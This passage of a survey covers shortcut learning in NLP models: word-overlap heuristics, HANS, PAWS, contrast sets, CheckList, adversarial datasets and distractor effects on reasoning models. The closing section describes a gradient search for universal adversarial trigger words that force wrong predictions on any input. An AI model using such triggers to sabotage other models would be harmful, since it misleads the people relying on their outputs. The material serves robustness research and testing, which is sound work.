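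In their first dataset, the shortcut is the question word. In the challenging version, a "who" question might come with a passage that names both Beyoncé and Lisa, so the model has to recognise a paraphrase to know which one is meant. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a model can find Beyoncé just by looking for a person. In the second dataset, the shortcut is word matching. The shortcut version includes both a sentence containing more than 75% of the question's content words and a paraphrase of that sentence. The challenging version includes only the paraphrase, which contains at most 25% of those words.

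Lai and colleagues varied the share of shortcut questions in training from 0% to 90%. As the share rose from 0% to 90%, BiDAF's score on the challenging questions in the first dataset fell from 69 to 55, while its score on shortcut questions changed little. In one passage, Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. Asked when he graduated, the model trained only on challenging questions correctly chose 1506. When trained on more than 70% shortcut questions, the model looked for a date but failed to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. Part of the drop could be due to having fewer challenging questions to learn from as the share of shortcut questions grew.

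They also compared how hard the two kinds of question are to learn. BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90 on its training data when trained only on shortcut questions, and 350 when trained only on challenging ones. They then masked parts of BERT's last layer to imitate a smaller model. To reach an F1 of 91, the model needed 96 units for the shortcut questions and 384 for the challenging ones.

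When the training data contained both kinds of question, the models improved on shortcut questions first, and the gap between the two scores widened quickly. For BiDAF on the first dataset, with 10% shortcut questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. With 90%, it stayed wide. Lai and colleagues attribute this to training taking the easiest way to reduce the average error. A model that has learned the shortcut already gets most of the training questions right, and the few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning anything harder. The same may be true of the rare exceptions to the overlap rule in MNLI.

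The order of learning fits this explanation well, but much of the 24-point gap must come from the challenging questions being harder, because the gap remained even when nine in ten training questions had no shortcut. Some of the challenging questions were also faulty. Lai and colleagues had produced the paraphrases by machine translation, which left 4 of the 80 questions they checked without a correct answer.

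Word matching may not be the easiest shortcut to learn. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that models that extract answers from a passage are more likely to learn cues about the answer's position than other shortcuts. This may be why the retrained BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence. The same study found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples needed in training for a model to score similarly where the shortcut works and where it fails.

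### Is matching words a bad way to read?

A defender of these systems could say that good readers match words too. Anyone looking for the date of a church will search the passage for the church's name, and programmers wrote similar rules by hand for older question-answering programs. An experiment by Min and colleagues partly supports this view. They gave graduate students 200 HotpotQA questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. The students scored 82.1 on F1, compared with 87.4 for others who had all ten paragraphs, so people evidently take one-step solutions when a question allows them.

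Related words can also clarify what a text is asking for. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a language model had to continue the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top suggestions included "love" and "football". When the prompt also included the fact that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the suggestions shifted towards "Spanish". The added fact made it clear that "language" was meant literally, though it didn't contain the answer.

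Matching words is therefore a reasonable strategy. The mistake is to treat a match as sufficient, as Joshi and colleagues argue about overlap in inference. A careful reader uses matching words to find a candidate and then checks that it answers the question. The best evidence on this point is Jia and Liang's human control, in which people saw the same false sentences and were occasionally misled, but their scores fell far less than the systems' did.

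Newer models are much better at reading comprehension, but passages that resemble the question can still mislead them. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on several tasks with added text. The table shows the models' scores on MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions.

| Model | No added text | Random document | Text written to resemble the question |
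|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

For Gemini and Qwen, nearly all of the drop in performance comes from the added text's resemblance to the question. DeepSeek does almost as badly when the added text is a random document, so its problem seems to be extra text in general. A language model wrote the question-like texts, and Lee and colleagues removed those that would help with the answer. But if some of the remaining texts contradict the real evidence, they could mislead a careful person too.

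Two other studies separate the effect of resemblance from that of length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) keeps the correct passage in place and fills a fixed amount of space with a mix of misleading passages and harmless filler such as "The grass is green". Across models and datasets, the harm is not proportional to the share of misleading passages. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors found by searching for relevant passages do more harm than the same number of random ones.

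The *UNREAL* result comes from NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence share few words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the question is which character has been to Dresden, and the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. A distractor can therefore look more like the question than the evidence does, so matching words is an especially poor strategy.

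Distraction also affects tasks that have little to do with finding a passage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode. This shows that the models are distractible, but not that shared words cause the distraction, because Akimitsu did not vary word overlap separately from the rest of the passage.

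A model may also rely on surface words only under some conditions. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", either alone or alongside a second task. With the second task, they more often rejected the sentence's strange literal meaning. Some seemed to assume from the words "bartender", "blend" and "cocktail" that the bartender did the blending, which is the more plausible event. Models used the grammar better without the second task, so this kind of failure doesn't mean that a model can only match words.

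## 2019: the HANS test of word-overlap heuristics

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to distinguish models that understand both sentences from models that only check for shared words. HANS is a diagnostic set, a test designed so that a model relying on a particular shortcut must fail a known part of it. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

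### Three rules, each a special case of the one before

HANS targets three rules that a model could learn from MNLI.

| Rule | Answers "entailment" when | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." "The lawyer danced." |
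| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." "The actor slept." |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. A complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as the clause "the actor slept", is always an unbroken run of words, and such a run contains only words from the premise. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in its premise but not a unit, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator danced. A model that uses the lexical overlap rule gets all three pairs wrong, while one that uses only the constituent rule gets just the last one wrong.

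### How often the rules work in MNLI

All three rules are usually right in the training data.

| Rule | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row's counts include those of the rows below it. Subtracting the subsequence counts from the lexical overlap counts leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis reorders or skips words. The overlap rule is right on 884 of these pairs and wrong on 189, an accuracy of only 82%, so MNLI contains more evidence against the rule for these pairs than for those in which the hypothesis copies a fragment of the premise.

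A second shortcut about negation can account for 133 of the 261 exceptions. A model using both shortcuts could be right on up to 2,291 of the 2,419 pairs, or about 95%. The other 128 exceptions include "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

However, pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, so a random sample of 512 would contain about three. Yet in Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, BERT had fully adopted the rule after training on about 512 pairs. Models probably extend the rule from the many pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

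### Building the test

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. One template for the subsequence rule has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the three rules has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs. To keep the results for the rules separate, the lexical overlap pairs leave out hypotheses that are unbroken runs of words from the premise, and the subsequence pairs leave out hypotheses that are complete grammatical units of the premise.

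Two further controls rule out other explanations for a model's answers. The vocabulary consists mainly of people and things people do to each other, so a sentence stays plausible when its nouns are swapped. If HANS had paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could have rejected the hypothesis as absurd without looking at the premise. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the constructions a template needs. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can recognize this only if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed".

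HANS has two labels, while models trained on MNLI choose among three, so McCoy and colleagues took the model's top choice and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Merging those two labels before training gave similar results. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, point out that when the labels are merged after prediction, a model that guesses at random will favour non-entailment, since two of its three possible answers count as non-entailment. A very low score on the non-entailment pairs therefore can't come from random guessing and requires a consistent preference for "entailment".

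### Four models and some human readers

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) compares the words of the two sentences, ignoring word order. ESIM reads the words of each sentence in order. SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence and combines the words phrase by phrase. The fourth was BERT.

On the HANS pairs where the right answer is "entailment", every model scored between 93% and 100% for each rule. Scores on the other half of the test were very different.

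| Model | MNLI test | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

DA and ESIM behaved almost exactly as the lexical overlap rule predicts. BERT did so only partly, and its accuracy varied by sentence type. It got 39% right on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. It correctly judged about half the time that "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The doctor resigned", but never that it does not entail "The lawyer danced". A model that only checked for shared words would have failed equally on all of these, so BERT must also have used other information.

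HANS is also fairly hard for people. Ninety-five online workers who passed attention checks averaged 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. Some HANS constructions are known to mislead readers. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. Nearly all the models' errors were on non-entailment pairs, but the workers were about equally accurate on those (77%) and on entailment pairs (75%), so a general preference for "entailment" cannot account for the workers' errors.

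### One hundred versions of BERT

The BERT results above come from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. On the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

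| Non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap | BERT in the HANS paper | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The BERT model in the HANS paper scored below the mean in every row, so it was a somewhat unlucky run. Another run of the same procedure got two thirds of the subject-object swaps right, so the paper's 0% on them doesn't show that BERT can't tell a subject from an object. The main finding holds up better, because even the best run was only slightly above 50% on the lexical overlap pairs as a whole. The means for the other two rules were 5% (subsequence) and 13% (constituent), with much less variation between runs.

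McCoy, Min and Linzen's explanation is that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences and still learn much the same grammar.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models by mixing the weights of two of them, θ_A and θ_B:

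θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

α runs from 0 to 1. If the two models have found variants of one solution, the mixtures should also do well on MNLI, so if the error rises in between, the models have probably found different solutions. The error stayed low when both models did well on the lexical overlap pairs or both did badly, and it rose when one did well and the other did badly. The models fell into a smaller group that treated sentences as unordered sets of words and a larger group that was sensitive to grammar. However, models that did well on the constituent pairs tended to be in the smaller group. Some of the runs that avoided the lexical overlap rule had apparently learned the constituent rule instead.

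### Architecture or training data?

The failures on HANS could come from the design of the models, from MNLI, or from both. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data, which is evidence that design matters. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against these rules that a model with access to grammar can use. However, SPINN's advantage is small, and part of it may come from answering "non-entailment" more often, since SPINN also made the most mistakes on the constituent pairs where "entailment" was correct. DA's design is certainly a limit, because DA cannot distinguish two sentences that have the same words in a different order.

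For BERT, the data seem more important. In other tests, BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought MNLI had probably not taught BERT that this difference matters for inference, since fine-tuning on such a small corpus was unlikely to have removed the ability. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training data, ESIM, SPINN and BERT all scored at least 90% on the non-entailment pairs for each rule, while DA scored only 26% on those for lexical overlap.

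Those results could mean that the models had only learned the templates. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) devised a better test in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. If BERT already represents the grammar but hasn't connected it to the task, a few examples of one construction should also help with others. If not, it will have to learn each construction separately. They added at most 1,215 pairs to the training data, made by swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences. Accuracy on HANS pairs with relative clauses, which the added examples did not target, rose from 33% to 83%. On passives, it rose only from 1% to 13%. BERT therefore seems to have already represented most of the grammar it needed, but perhaps not passives.

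Rajaee and colleagues' experiment with small training samples also points to the data, though less clearly, because balancing word overlap in the training examples weakened the bias but didn't reliably prevent it. With 64 ordinary training examples, BERT got 99.4% of the entailment pairs in HANS right and 1.1% of the others. When the examples were balanced across levels of overlap, the figures were 69.8% and 35.1%. But with 512 balanced examples, they were 86.8% and 15.8%, and results varied widely between runs.

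The 100 runs make it harder to choose between the two explanations, because they all used the same design and data, yet their scores on swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. It seems that MNLI and BERT's design together don't determine which rule the model learns.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for the word-overlap rule inside a single fine-tuned BERT. They used a program to remove about half of its attention heads, which pass information between words, while trying to keep the model's answers the same. They did this with 12 random seeds, and all 12 reduced networks scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI. On one type of HANS pair with "if", however, the networks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. When they removed about 70% of the heads, accuracy on MNLI was still 74–76%, but the networks failed almost all the HANS non-entailment pairs.

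Nine heads were present in all of these networks, and four of the nine mainly link words that occur in both sentences. Removing such heads from the full model made it much worse on HANS, even though they look like the source of the overlap rule. During training, the nine heads were in place before BERT started to improve on HANS, and the improvement coincided with the use of additional heads. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns to detect simple features such as repeated words, and then learns to build on them. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that overlap is relevant to entailment but not sufficient for it. For example, a model has to detect that "doctor" occurs in both sentences before it can compare what the doctor does in each.

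### Narrow templates and the opposite bias

Templates give HANS its precision, but they also make its sentences very similar to each other. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured the effect of this on scores. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Across training runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

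Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum is over all pairs of different examples. It is large when many examples tend to go right or wrong together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation between runs was 1.51 percentage points. Without the second term it would have been 0.10. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.18. By this measure, the score on 30,000 HANS pairs is about as unstable as a score on 130 unrelated ones. Zhou and colleagues still consider such tests useful, provided that researchers report several runs, but they recommend more varied sentences.

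HANS scores also depend on details of the software. Bhargava and colleagues found published scores for ordinary BERT between 50.0% and 62.5%, while their own program averaged 69% over 16 runs with the same architecture. Small differences between two models' HANS scores therefore mean little. Unfamiliar grammar may also explain some of the failures, as noted earlier.

HANS also tests only pairs with high word overlap. At low overlap, as the opening section showed, BERT leans towards "non-entailment". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias, and RoBERTa has it too. When fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis's words came from the premise, RoBERTa got 96.0% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 68.6% of the entailment pairs. In one entailment pair from this range, the premise is "Several young people sit at a table playing poker", and the hypothesis describes youthful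 human beings around a flat surface with a card game. A model could get every HANS pair right and still label this one "non-entailment". Methods that raised HANS scores did little for such pairs.

Low accuracy on these pairs is not conclusive evidence of a shortcut, because they depend on synonyms and general knowledge, and a model with a poor vocabulary would fail on them too. An experiment by Bhargava and colleagues also shows that less overlap doesn't always push a model towards "non-entailment". They inserted stray characters into 30% of the content words in MNLI examples on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence, which reduced the number of exact matches. If low overlap alone caused the reverse bias, the models should have recognised fewer entailments. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailment pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions. RoBERTa's changed in the same directions,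 by 12 and 8 points. Misspelling a word differs from replacing it with a new one, so the two findings can both be right, but the effect of overlap evidently depends on what replaces the shared words.

### PAWS: the same words, another meaning

Shared words cause similar errors in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but describe different trips. A standard training set for the task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

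*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, built from Quora and Wikipedia sentences. A program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names, and a language model selected the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps change the meaning, so Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which usually preserves the meaning. People corrected or rejected the swapped sentences. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. Because the sentences began as real text, they are more varied than those in HANS.

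The table gives accuracy for the Quora part of PAWS. DIIN is a network that compares the two sentences word by word.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DA | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of the pairs in this part are paraphrases. If the test portion has the same balance, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and the models trained only on QQP did little better than that. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, slightly more than DA and ESIM scored after training on PAWS. Their large gains may therefore come mostly from switching default answers, and only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to use word order.

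The Wikipedia part supports this reading for DA. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 56% there. After training on those pairs, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8% and DA 57.1%, while ESIM beat that baseline with 67.2%, DIIN scored 88.6% and BERT 90.4%. The training data and the model's design both matter, since even BERT follows the overlap rule without enough counterexamples, and training on counterexamples barely helps a model that can't represent word order.

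The rule also seems to work similarly inside BERT for both tasks. Juneja and colleagues found that models trained on QQP fell into two groups, and a model's group predicted its PAWS score well. Bhaskar and colleagues found eight heads in all their reduced QQP networks. Many were the same heads as for MNLI, and they too linked repeated words. Since both models started from the same pretrained BERT, pretraining probably supplies the ability to match words, and fine-tuning teaches the model to treat a match as a "yes".

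## 2019–2021: edited pairs, checklists and adversarially collected data

HANS exposed the overlap rule because McCoy and colleagues already suspected it and could build pairs on which it fails. Such a diagnostic set cannot reveal rules its designers haven't thought of, so HANS could not show, for example, that a model treats "cat" as a sign of contradiction. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) adds that experts who write test examples tend, knowingly or not, to favour phenomena their field already studies. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers therefore tried several ways of finding failures without specifying the cue in advance.

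### Small edits that change the answer

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its authors, make small changes to its test examples. Most of these changes altered the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The editors did not see a model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. If an edit changes the right answer but leaves an accidental cue in place, the cue now suggests the wrong answer, even if nobody has noticed the cue.

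In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make similar edits to film reviews and SNLI pairs. For each SNLI pair, workers rewrote the premise twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, and did the same for the hypothesis. Other workers checked the labels.

In one pair, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", which makes the hypothesis false. The two versions are a minimal pair because one small edit changes the right answer. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gives both versions the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. A model that uses only word overlap must also get at least one wrong, because three of the hypothesis's five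 words ("a", "woman", "a") occur in each premise.

Other edits are weaker tests of whether a model relies on overlap. The hypothesis "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket" follows from a premise about a girl in yellow shorts who "has a tennis ball in her left pocket". Deleting "in her left pocket" from the premise makes the pair neutral, but it also lowers the overlap from 8/9 to 6/9, so a model that relied on overlap might still switch to the correct answer.

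| Model trained on all of SNLI | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| Hypothesis-only network | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |

The 15.4% score follows almost entirely from the design. Each hypothesis comes with two revised premises, and neither has the original label. The network therefore gets both wrong when it guesses the original label, and one right when it guesses another. With 69% accuracy on the originals, it should score about (100 − 69)/2 = 15.5%. BERT did far better, so it often used the premise, but it still lost 36 points. Odd sentences, such as a revised premise about a cycling "competition for people above 7 ft", may have caused some of the loss.

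On film reviews, BERT's accuracy dropped only from 93.2% to 88.3%, while a simple word-count classifier's dropped from 87.8% to 60.9%. Such classifiers had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, and the workers had no reason to change those words.

### Scoring a whole set

Gardner and colleagues score models by contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. A model that ignores the edited words gives both versions of a minimal pair the same answer, so it could average 50% accuracy but would have zero consistency.

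The table shows five of the ten datasets, each with a model that was among the best at the time. The measure of accuracy varies by task.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
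| NLVR2, judging statements about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English, grammatical analysis | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because the model must get both versions right. If its successes on the two versions were independent, consistency would equal the product of the two accuracy scores. For IMDb, that is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the actual 77.8%, so consistency adds little information beyond the two scores. For the grammar task, the product is 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. That model got exactly one version right more often than independence would predict, as a model that ignored the edit would.

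In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The model seems to have attached the phrase to the same word regardless of what came after "with". Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test would have exposed this, because any particular sequence of three words is rare.

The edited examples may also be harder. To check, the researchers answered examples from four datasets themselves, with nobody judging their own edits. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. Their largest drop was on Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, where the model lost 15.1 points. Difficulty could explain some of the models' losses, but probably not most of them. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because a few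 edits can show that a model fails near an example but can't show that it would handle every other edit.

Edited pairs have been less successful as training data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 original and edited pairs or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The models trained on edited data did no better on MNLI and worse on the stress test that adds "and false is not true". One likely reason is that five versions of the same example vary less than five different examples. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited pairs for testing.

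### CheckList: three types of test

An edited test set covers only what the original examples happen to be about. CheckList, a method and program from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, starts instead from a list of abilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. For each ability, testers write up to three types of test:

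- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples with known answers. A program that judges sentiment should call "The food is not poor" positive or neutral.
- **Invariance:** a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- **Directional expectation:** a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

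Templates with interchangeable words turn each test idea into hundreds of examples. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
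| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end. Evidently, few of the ordinary sentences had the negation at the end, or they offered other clues to the answer.

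Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model trained on the Quora question pairs. It called "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" duplicates, as a model relying on word overlap would. But it called "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" different questions, although they have identical words and mean the same thing. It failed every test of both kinds, so word overlap alone can't explain its answers.

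CheckList seems to help people find problems they would otherwise miss. The Microsoft team found many previously unknown faults in its own service in about five hours, although it already had tests for some of the same abilities, including negation. In another experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing BERT on question pairs. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth investigating. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the benefit apparently came from the list. CheckList suggests more things to test, but it still depends on people's ideas about what might go wrong.

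### Writing examples until the model fails

In adversarial data collection, people see a model's answers and try to make it fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. If the model labelled it correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, other people checked the label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new examples and started another round.

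One passage defined a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted "entailment". Most of the hypothesis's content words occur in the passage, so the overlap rule may have caused the error, but nobody needed to suspect that rule to find the error.

In the first round, 18.3% of the hypotheses caused confirmed errors in a large version of BERT. With groups of RoBERTa models, the rate fell to 8.1% in the second round and 8.6% in the third, which added new kinds of text. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

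The ANLI test sets contain only confirmed errors, in equal numbers for each label, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, with ANLI and a fact-checking dataset added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same, but without premises | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

On the last two rounds of ANLI, giving RoBERTa the premise as well as the hypothesis raised its accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the test, because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI still scored about 86% on MNLI. But the score without premises is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the workers' hypotheses still contained cues to the label.

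### Is the test tied to the model?

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial test sets, which are built from examples that an existing model gets wrong, because a new model can come out ahead just by making different mistakes. If models A and B each get 10 of 100 examples wrong, with no errors in common, then A scores 0% and B scores 100% on a test made up of A's ten errors, although both score 90% on the full set. Such a test can also leave out skills that the task requires but that the original model already has.

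In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found some support for this objection. They trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI, and most scored no better than guessing on ANLI's second and third rounds. Only the largest models from DeBERTa, a newer family, did better. The large RoBERTa, which workers had tried to fool in those rounds, did worse than the others, scoring markedly below chance.

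Researchers also used programs to select hard examples. For each of 18 models, they removed the test examples that simple classifiers could label correctly using the model's internal representations. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI examples, and the ranking of the models depended on which one was used for filtering. The stronger the filtering model, the less human annotators had agreed on the labels of the remaining examples. Some of these examples may be hard only because their labels are doubtful.

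In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions normally or to write questions that would fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a collection of 12 ordinary datasets.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) got a better result from a longer experiment, reported in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected inference examples for 20 rounds and updated the model after each one. Experts wrote the test examples without a model. Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, but by the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors. Frequent updates may prevent workers from repeatedly exploiting the same weakness. However, the training and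 test examples were all about the same ten passages, so the result may not hold for a broader collection.

### Trigger words that work on any text

Programs can search for failures too. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a word or short phrase t that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer ỹ on as many inputs x as possible. The search minimises the average of

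L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where f(t; x) is the model's output when t comes before x, and L is small when that output is close to ỹ. The search starts with a neutral word such as "the". The model represents each word as a list of numbers, e, and the gradient ∇L shows how small changes to those numbers would affect L. The program estimates the effect of switching to another word, e′, as

(e′ − e) · ∇L

It tries the words with the lowest values and repeats the process on new batches of examples.

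On SNLI, adding the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03% and made Decomposable Attention change its answer to "contradiction" on 99.43% of them. It also cut a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%, although the search that found the word had not used that model.

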